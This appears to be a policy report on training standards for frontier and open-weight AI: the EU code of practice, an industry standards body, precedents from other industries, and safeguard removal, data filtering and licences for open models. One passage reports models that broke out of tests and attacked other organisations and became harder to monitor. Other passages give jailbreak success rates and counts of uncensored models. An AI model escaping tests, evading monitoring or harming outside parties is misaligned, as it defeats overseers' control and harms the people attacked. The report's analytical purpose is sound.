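The AI Act also places legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe, with extra duties for the most advanced models. Since July 2025, companies have been able to sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that don't sign have to show it by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Because the law applies to developers whether or not they sign, the code is the best current test of whether a standard can change how large labs train models.

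The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that applies to the most advanced models. That part goes further into training than the joint pledges do. Signatories must identify severe risks, define measurable levels of danger, and decide whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin. They may "only proceed with the development" or release of a model if they judge the risks acceptable. Anthropic signed the code, so it still has a commitment of this kind even though in February it withdrew its own promise to pause. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul pledge, but must justify them to a regulator.

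Signatories must also adopt safety measures that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and further fine-tuning. The chapter's eight examples include filtering training data (such as data that might make a model's written reasoning unfaithful) and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. Since these are only examples, a company could rely on output filters and restricted access instead, as long as it could defend that choice.

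This freedom might shrink over time. According to the chapter's introduction, signatories will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk. Suppose most large labs removed virology papers from their training data and published evidence that it worked. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could then ask the remaining signatories why they hadn't done the same. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard works similarly, except that Anthropic decides when the promise applies.

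The reporting duties are the chapter's most useful contribution to verification. By the time a company releases a model, it must normally give the AI Office a report covering the model's architecture, training method and data, its safety measures, and their limitations. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. It must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The company normally can't delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

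A signatory that filed a false report would face consequences beyond embarrassment. But competitors see at most a published summary, so the code gives rival labs little extra reason to trust each other.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the companies that have signed. The table shows the position in September 2026.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 14 others |
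| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 signatories at the start. The list has since become shorter, but all the large companies named then are still on it. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many developers accepted a burden, because the experts who led the drafting expected the safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The chapter is optional for everyone else, and the duties a small company takes on by signing it may never be a burden.

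xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected those on transparency and copyright, calling the copyright rules an overreach. It evidently didn't expect the safety chapter to be the most expensive part. Meta refused the whole code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also names the three Chinese companies as non-signatories. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published the weights of major models, which may make some of the chapter's demands harder for them to meet. It doesn't prove that this is why they stayed out.

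### What changed in August 2026

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market get a further year (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The office now enforces requirements that all providers publish a summary of their training content and that the most advanced developers address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). The summary could show that a lab had used a certain scientific archive, but probably not which papers it had removed.

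Companies began preparing before the deadline. On 31 July, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its work matched the code. The timing suggests that OpenAI was paying attention to enforcement, but a company can explain how its existing practices fit a code without changing them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a complaints tool and a channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could matter a good deal for training constraints, since an employee may know about a training run that isn't in any report.

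In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. It later asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which it might open that month or in January.

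These cases may decide how far the Act applies to training. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the exemption covered the incidents, which happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that such incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Training also takes place before release, so if the companies win on a broad reading of the exemption, the AI Office will find it harder to act on what labs do at that stage.

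Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. If the office had a one-in-ten chance of catching a violation, the expected fine would be at most 0.3% of yearly sales, or about one day's sales. That is plenty to make a lab run a cheap data filter, but not to make it accept a constraint that drove away many customers. Removal from the European market would be a much stronger threat, if the Commission were willing to use it.

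The AI Office would find it hard to raise the chance of detection with its present staff. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit and said that nobody there was assigned to track frontier developments. Uuk describes an open letter objecting that the most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves, and asking the EU to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as computing power.

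The evidence so far is that most leading Western labs will sign a detailed standard when the law already requires something similar. It is still unknown whether they train differently as a result, and no one has published a comparison of how signatories and non-signatories trained their models before and after the code.

### An American standards body for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices brokerage firms. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

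The standards body would test models for dangerous skills and signs of deception. Labs would first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Startups and universities whose models fell below the frontier would be exempt.

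Nearly all of this concerns finished models. The main exception is the proposal that the tests ensure certain good practices, including readable output that helps people understand a model's reasoning. Such a rule could discourage developers from choosing architectures that hide reasoning, a choice they make before training.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares Demis Hassabis's plan for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog with the plans of two rivals. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power from its first day to block releases, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Sam Altman favoured an international forum that certified countries and companies. All three wanted outsiders to test the strongest models. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the watchdog operating by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

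Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the White House soon began to review a proposal based on FINRA. The effort then stalled. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an account from the Chinese financial press, 李 attributes this to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia, and adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

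Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to start a body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but that the companies have not said how it would enforce them. The White House accord requires its signatories to hire auditors by 31 December, which may well be before anyone can certify them.

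This version leaves out much of what gives FINRA its power. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A lab could ignore the new authority or resign from it. Mark, writing on the EA Forum, argues that supervised self-regulation could solve the collective-action problem by making safety requirements binding on every lab. Companies would sit on the board with independent directors approved by the supervising agency. That argument depends on supervision, which the companies' current plan lacks.

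Critics also worry about who would write the rules. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere signed the European code, so it doesn't object to standards in general. The concern is reasonable, since large labs can afford a complicated certification more easily than small ones. It is weaker for a rule that exempts small developers. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, which avoids one form of unfairness but leaves out several important competitors.

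### What happened in other industries

A 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In response, the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to follow the program's codes on safety and pollution. At first the program required no outside audits, and the association didn't expel companies that failed to comply.

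*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. It used government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and industry. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were more likely to join. After joining, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. The programme apparently gave some poor performers a good reputation without making them do more to cut emissions.

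A later study supports this. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct statistically for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership made them roughly two thirds less likely. The difference makes sense if members acted in their own interest, because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly hurt the neighbours. Both estimates depend on the statistical correction, so their exact sizes are somewhat uncertain.

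Voluntary standards may work better when they require outside audits. ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard, similar in design to ISO/IEC 42001, and companies must pass an outside audit to be certified. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied more than 3,700 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with government pollution rules. Their *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), a study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified ones also reduced their emissions more. Both studies tried to account for cleaner plants being more likely to join.

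The standard had less effect in Mexico. Blackman (2012), in *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?*, used records from more than 80,000 facilities and found that a fine from the environmental regulator roughly doubled a plant's chance of getting certified over the next three years. But certification had no large, lasting effect on whether the plant obeyed the rules. Regulatory pressure can evidently lead companies to seek certification without changing much else.

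The most encouraging case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO shows the grades to the heads of the other utilities but not to the public, and the industry's insurer uses them to set premiums. James Ellis, then INPO's head, testified in 2010 that a typical plant had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s and now had no automatic shutdowns in a year.

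The improvement can't all be credited to INPO, because every American operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government regulator also became stricter after the accident. INPO's peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shown that it would act. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the two worked together. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much success. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left.

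Like AI developers, companies that make DNA to order sell something that customers could misuse. Since 2009, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which says it represents about 80% of the world's capacity to make DNA to order, have agreed to check orders for dangerous sequences and to vet their customers. A company that does this pays for the checks and may lose a sale, while the benefit goes to the public.

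Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers to test their screening. All but two shipped the fragments. The test measured how well screening stops a skilled buyer, so screening may still be useful against careless ones. But the result shows that a voluntary promise to screen can leave a large gap when nobody routinely tests how well the screening works.

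| Programme | Members | Outside checks | Penalties | Regulator in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, first decade | Large chemical companies | None required | Expulsion possible but unused | Enforced pollution law, not the code |
| ISO 14001 | Any organisation | Regular audits | Loss of certificate | Enforced pollution law, not the standard |
| INPO | All American nuclear operators | Inspection about every two years | Higher premiums, pressure from peers | Could close a plant |
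| Gene-synthesis screening | Most of the industry by capacity | No routine tests | Little beyond loss of membership | Mainly issued guidance |

Four programmes can't show which feature matters most, especially since INPO had every feature at once. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) makes a narrower comparison of four trade associations. The forestry and paper association, which expelled companies for non-compliance, attracted cleaner firms than average, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones. Penalties can therefore improve a programme before anyone uses them, because companies that don't intend to comply have less reason to join.

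### How AI training differs

The Responsible Care studies were possible only because American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they had joined the programme. AI developers face no comparable reporting requirement for training. If a standard for data filtering attracted mostly careless labs, outsiders might not find out for years. The contrast between accidents and pollution probably applies to AI too. Labs will be quicker to train away behaviour that embarrasses them, such as deleting a customer's files, than to remove knowledge that mainly endangers strangers.

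ISO 14001 shows that auditing an organization's procedures can help, but factories change more slowly than AI models. Auditors typically renew a management certificate every three years and visit once a year in between. A large lab may train and release several models between visits. Certification could cover these changes if it required the lab to run a fixed check before every training run, such as inspecting the reward function's inputs, and to keep the result for the auditor. The auditor would still have to confirm that the lab had recorded every run.

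The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had few members, as would a similar body for frontier AI, where a handful of labs could all suffer if one of them caused a disaster. INPO also shows that a group can enforce standards without publishing its findings, which is encouraging for labs that redact their evaluators' reports. But American utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they could let engineers from other utilities inspect their plants and copy what worked. Labs compete for the same customers, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. They would need inspectors who work for none of them, and some reason to believe that those inspectors won't leak what they learn.

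The insurance incentive used in the nuclear industry would also be difficult to copy for AI. Nuclear operators depended on a shared insurer that tied their premiums to grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so a poor grade cost them money. An insurer could charge an AI lab more for skipping an outside inspection of its training, but a lab that can manage without insurance could go without coverage.

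The gene-synthesis test is the easiest to repeat in AI, at least for some constraints. Anyone can submit a dangerous request and see whether a model refuses it. A tester can also fine-tune an open-weight model and measure how quickly it learns hazardous biology. Neither method would reveal whether a developer had kept the chain of thought out of the reward.

Just as a dishonest buyer can look for a DNA synthesis company that doesn't screen orders, a user refused by one AI model can look for a less careful one. If most of the market joins a standards body, that may be enough to reduce accidents by the largest labs, but not to stop a determined person from finding a company that hasn't joined.

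Slow drafting also limits how precise a standard can be, because a rule that names a particular filter may be out of date by the time a committee approves it. The European drafters took nine months and recommended reviews roughly every two years, so they mostly required "state-of-the-art" methods and left the choice to the companies. That wording lasts longer but is harder to enforce. A standards body could instead specify the result a filter must achieve and update the test every few months, much as Hassabis proposed for tests of finished models. Someone outside the labs would have to maintain the test, because a lab that knows the questions in advance can train its model to answer them.

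## What open-weight developers do, and what shapes their choices

Open-weight developers pay the full cost of safety training, but users can undo much of that training, so the same spending protects the public less than it would with a closed model.

The five-developer example shows how much this matters. Adopting a constraint cost 3, and each adoption was worth 1 to every developer. Suppose now that all five publish their weights, and that only a share $s$ of the protection survives what users do to the models. If all five adopt, each gains

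$$5s-3$$

which is positive only if $s$ exceeds 0.6. Below that, even a binding contract with perfect verification wouldn't help, because the developers would all be better off without it. If each adoption were also worth 5 to the public before any tampering, a law could still be justified until $s$ fell to 0.3.

The size of $s$ depends on who would cause the harm. A shop that runs a chatbot doesn't want it to insult customers, so it has no reason to remove the training that prevents this, and $s$ is close to 1. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has a strong reason to remove the model's refusals, so $s$ may be close to 0. Open-weight developers therefore have a decent commercial reason to make their models polite and reliable, but a much weaker one to make them refuse attackers.

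### How often people remove safeguards

Removing a model's refusals takes little money or computing power, and most people who want a model without them don't have to do it themselves, because one person can alter a model and upload the result for everyone else. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, many of which run on home computers. Makers published about 89 altered models a month until the work became largely automated in late 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

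Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. Deleting an original does little to limit access, because copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The two studies collected their models differently, so their totals don't show a trend.

By the earlier count, people had deliberately removed the safeguards from fewer than 2% of the site's language models, and some users of these modified models only want fewer lectures. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on or recommending such models and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. These counts show that removing safeguards is easy and popular, but they don't measure the resulting harm.

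Safeguards can also disappear by accident. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may weaken the safety training without noticing. This lowers $s$ even for honest users, whom an open-weight developer has the most reason to protect.

### Why missing knowledge lasts longer

Safety fine-tuning teaches a model not to use knowledge it still has, so a user can undo it just by changing the model's behaviour. If the developer filtered that knowledge out of the pretraining data, the user has to find good material on the subject, prepare it and train the model on it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call data filtering one of the most durable defences available for open weights, and the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues support this.

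Filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on simple tendencies such as toxic language, and its effectiveness also depends on how it is done. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model.

Only organisations that pretrain models can make this choice, which keeps the number of decision-makers small. But an attacker can pick whichever model has the knowledge, so one capable unfiltered model may undo everyone else's restraint. That makes filtering something like the all-or-nothing game. With seven developers, a cost of 3 and a benefit of 5, each would need to be about 92% confident in each of the other six. If filtering cost only 0.5, which is closer to the small loss that experiments have found, 68% would be enough:

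$$q^6>\frac{0.5}{5}=0.1,\quad\text{so}\quad q>0.1^{1/6}\approx0.68$$

A cheap filter is therefore worth adopting even with considerable doubt about the others.

### What the main developers say they do

OpenAI described the most extensive precautions when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It had removed some hazardous chemical, biological and nuclear text from the pretraining data and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Its own researchers also tried to train a dangerous version before release, and concluded that it did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. Sam Altman had delayed the release for more safety tests, pointing out that the company couldn't take the weights back.

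Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes filtering out websites with a lot of personal information or adult content. It also describes safety fine-tuning, which Meta scored on both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta released the next generation of Llama without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Meta has since kept its most capable model proprietary, according to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a blog essay on biosecurity by Sophie.

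In its paper on R1, the model whose safety reward covered its visible reasoning, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate. The company reported better results when it added its own risk-control system, but people who download R1 don't get that system. Alibaba reported labelling more than 30 trillion tokens of text by several qualities, including safety, to help select training data for its Qwen3 models, but it said little about what it removed.

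Moonshot's paper on Kimi K2 describes using one AI model to invent attacks, which the company then used in safety training. Mistral took a lighter approach, releasing its first model in 2023 with a notice that it had no moderation mechanisms. Two years later, Özcan and colleagues found that the company had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further testing of dangerous capabilities.

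These accounts vary too much in detail to be used to rank the developers. A developer that writes little about safety training may still do a lot of it, so outside tests are more useful.

### How the models perform in tests

NIST's AI centre, CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the range of scores and notes that the American group included gpt-oss. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested a later DeepSeek model in *Security Stress Test*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Beijing company's model, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the stronger model that Moonshot released a month later.

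| Model | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | NIST | Complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | FAR.AI | Refused every direct harmful request, but attackers got past its safeguards in 98–100% of tests |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits |
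| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations |

The best comparison of Alibaba, Meta and Mistral is *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a Cisco study of eight open-weight models. Success rates for attacks spread over several messages ranged from 26% against a small Google model to 93% against Mistral's Large-2. The researchers attributed much of the difference to how far each developer had put safety ahead of capability.

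TechRepublic reports that the American models, including the open-weight gpt-oss, complied with harmful requests in 5–12% of jailbreak tests, compared with 95–100% for DeepSeek's. A developer can evidently publish weights and still train a model to resist common jailbreaks, so the weak results of other open-weight models probably reflect priorities or money more than openness itself.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows what a developer does when it cares only about visible safety. The model refused everything a journalist or ordinary customer might try, but a published jailbreak for its predecessor worked on it unchanged. GLM-5.2's mixed record also makes commercial sense, because few legitimate customers make openly malicious requests, while security firms pay for help with exploits.

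Two things weaken the national comparison. CAISI tested the closed American models in 2026 with their outside filters on, so the results don't reflect training alone. The American government also has an interest in the outcome, and its commerce secretary presented the 2025 evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". But FAR.AI found the same weakness in DeepSeek's models, and British testers reached the same conclusion about Kimi K3.

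All these tests use prompts, and CAISI warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards no matter how well it resists jailbreaks. A good score is therefore much better evidence that a developer was willing to spend resources on safety training than that the public is well protected.

### A framework written for open weights

In 2026 Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the first detailed risk framework for the most capable open-weight models. Tse and colleagues ask developers to assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced user could make from the weights, instead of the model as released. Under this test, a capability acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous to release in an open-weight one.

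The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can fully release a green model if even its altered versions would pose a broadly acceptable risk. It should release a yellow model in stages, or only to approved users, and should hold back a red one. A model's zone depends on its capabilities, who might use it, where they might run it and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement across these factors rather than a numerical limit, so two developers could both follow the framework and still put the same model in different zones.

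The framework recommends filtering hazardous text before pretraining and then adding safety training designed to survive tampering. It also recommends that developers estimate in advance how much more dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. That difference tends to grow with the model's size, so the estimate could affect whether developers train a larger model at all. The framework doesn't specify which texts to remove or how outsiders could check.

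Its requirements depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most thorough testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified checks. This is sensible if a weaker model adds little to what people can already do, but it also lets a developer avoid the stricter requirements by waiting for closed labs to move ahead. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk add up over successive releases. Each developer could truthfully call a 3% increase small, but twenty releases that each raised the risk by that much would raise the total by about 80%.

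Z.ai had already tried a staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls. Vetted security partners got access first. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner wasn't a disinterested observer, because his organisation later wrote the framework with Z.ai.

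The delay was real but short. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections as screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays in the weights that people download. Z.ai is the only developer clearly attached to the framework so far. If DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot adopted it, that would be much better evidence that the framework can change what competitors do.

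Governments have put little pressure on open-weight developers to follow such a framework. The American government's review of new models seems to exclude open-weight ones, partly because Nvidia and a start-up association campaigned for the exclusion, according to Tech Policy Press. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases from China have continued, although observers have predicted since early 2025 that China would restrict them. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

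### Biological models

Some developers of biological AI have adopted the constraint that the framework recommends. In 2025, the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. They published the weights, code and data, and reported that the model performed poorly on the excluded viruses, as they had intended.

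The exclusion made the tool worse for researchers who study human viruses, but had little effect on those who study human genes or bacteria. The developers didn't have to satisfy customers, and they had a scientific reputation to protect. EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein models, faced more commercial pressure and made a similar choice in 2024. It removed viral and toxin sequences from the training data of the small model it published, and offered its largest model only through an interface it controlled.

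Further training can partly undo data filtering. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained Evo 2 further on data from human viruses and restored some of the predictive ability it lacked, though its performance was still modest. Filtering protects less when the missing data is public and easy to collect, as many genetic sequences are. A developer could still reasonably filter, because users would then need some expertise to restore the ability, but it shouldn't assume that no one will do so.

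Exclusion hasn't become a norm across the field, despite two prominent examples. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, surveyed more than 370 biological AI models and found that only about 3% had any safeguards. This figure exaggerates the neglect, because many of these models do one narrow job and may not need safeguards.

The field's best-known pledge doesn't require signatories to make their models worse either. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who design proteins with AI promised, among other things, to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and to help assess the risks of their own systems. The DNA commitment is specific and easy to follow, but it leaves most of the work to the suppliers.

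### The pledge against child sexual abuse material

Developers have made stronger written commitments to keep child sexual abuse material out of training data. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images, included links to about 1,000 confirmed abuse images. Developers had used the list to train popular image models. In April 2024, ten companies accepted principles drawn up by All Tech Is Human and Thorn, a child-protection non-profit. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Meta, Mistral, Stability AI and Civitai, which publish or host open models.

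The signatories promised to source training data responsibly, remove abuse material from it and report any they confirm. The guidance behind the pledge also advises developers of image models to keep pictures of children and adult sexual content out of the same training data, because a model can combine what it learns from each. This is a clear training constraint, unlike most of what companies promised in the joint pledges on general AI safety.

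It was also unusually easy to accept. Possessing the material is a crime, no legitimate customer wants it, and a company caught using it would face a scandal. Each developer gains by removing it whatever its rivals do, so the developers didn't need to trust one another. Separating depictions of children from adult content is harder to accept, because some customers want one model that can draw both.

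In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained on data with most sexual images removed. Users complained that the filter had also made the model worse at drawing people, and the company relaxed it within weeks. Many users kept using version 1.5. Open-weight developers can't withdraw earlier releases when they adopt a new constraint, so they compete with their own older models as well as with other companies.

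Signatories agreed to publish their progress, and Thorn has reported more often on some of the smaller ones. Metaphysic, which makes visual effects, reported checking all its training datasets. Civitai hosts other people's models, so its reports mostly covered blocked requests and models removed from its site. The reports are more specific than anything the 2023 White House pledge produced, but the companies supplied the information, and outsiders can't inspect most of the datasets.

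The results so far are disappointing, though the pledge isn't entirely to blame. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated abuse material, but many of those tools descend from models released before the pledge. The same year, Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products, reported that in its tests two models from Mistral, a signatory, were 60 times as likely as leading closed models to produce text that facilitated child exploitation. The closed models may have had filters as well as training, but a gap that large suggests signatories interpreted their duties very differently.

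### Licences that disappear

Open-weight developers can also forbid harmful uses in a licence. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) traces how such terms spread through early open models, including Meta's Llama 2 and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon. Some licences try to bind later users too. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) explains that anyone who shares the project's coding model must pass on similar restrictions and an equally good model card, a document describing the model.

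A licence takes almost no effort to write and doesn't affect a model's performance, yet most developers leave out restrictions on use. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% had a permissive licence such as Apache or MIT, which allows almost any use. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but its model cards and licences don't mention it.

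A norm that long predates AI partly shapes which licences open-weight developers choose. The official definition of open source doesn't allow a licence to restrict use in any field of work, so a developer whose licence bans weapons research can't call it open source. Companies that want programmers to adopt their models have good reason to choose a licence that programmers already know and trust.

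The restrictions that do exist tend to get lost. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, traced more than 130,000 models descended from ones with restrictions. The share that still showed evidence of them halved about every 1.31 steps, where a step might be fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model. After $h$ steps the share is roughly

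$$2^{-h/1.31}$$

which gives 59% after one step, 20% after three and 7% after five. From the seventh generation on, at least 80% of models had too little public evidence for anyone to tell which restrictions applied.

More licence terms disappear when programmers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that programmers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of these steps. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for AI models, such as those that ban surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the time. A restriction may still legally bind users after the notice is gone, but users who never see it are unlikely to obey it.

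Enforcement of these licences is also weak. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warns that they are untested in court and may give developers a "false sense of security". Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes despite an explicit ban. A gap in a model's knowledge has a clear advantage over licence terms because every copy of the model inherits the gap automatically.

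### Documentation and hosting platforms

Better documentation could at least tell later developers which constraints a model had. Chae and colleagues found safety-related terms in 75.2% of the model cards, but many contained only general warnings, with no description of how the model was tested. Popular models were no better documented than others, so users evidently don't reward good documentation enough for it to spread. Documentation differed mainly by company, and Meta and Google mentioned safety more often than Alibaba did.

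Model cards also became shorter from one generation of models to the next, and more of them were automatically generated, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). *Don't Trust the Label* reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have their training datasets listed in the field provided. Someone who wanted a base model trained on filtered data would therefore struggle to identify one.

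Hosting platforms have more influence over the thousands of small developers than any other organisation does, because nearly all of these developers upload to the same few sites. So far the platforms have made little use of that influence. Hugging Face has a content policy, but *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that only 16.5% of the altered models carried the platform's warning label, and the label doesn't stop anyone from downloading them.

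A platform could instead require every upload to declare its parent models, its restrictions and whether its developer had filtered the pretraining data. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, requiring developers to declare licence terms helped even with moderate enforcement. A rule that only copied terms from parent to child models needed almost perfect enforcement, because many parents had no terms to copy. Declarations about data would be harder to check, but a developer who made a false one would be telling a specific lie, which is riskier than saying nothing.

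Platforms also respond to the companies they depend on. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment processors and new laws. Its users wanted those models, and years of criticism hadn't led to a ban. A payment company or cloud provider can impose the same condition on thousands of developers, too many to negotiate with individually.

### How developers see their responsibility

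Interviews help explain why individual developers leave these decisions to others. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people. The contributors knew that some people used the software to cause harm, but many felt they couldn't prevent this because open-source licences let anyone use software for any purpose. Some also thought the technology was neutral, or that someone else would have built it anyway.

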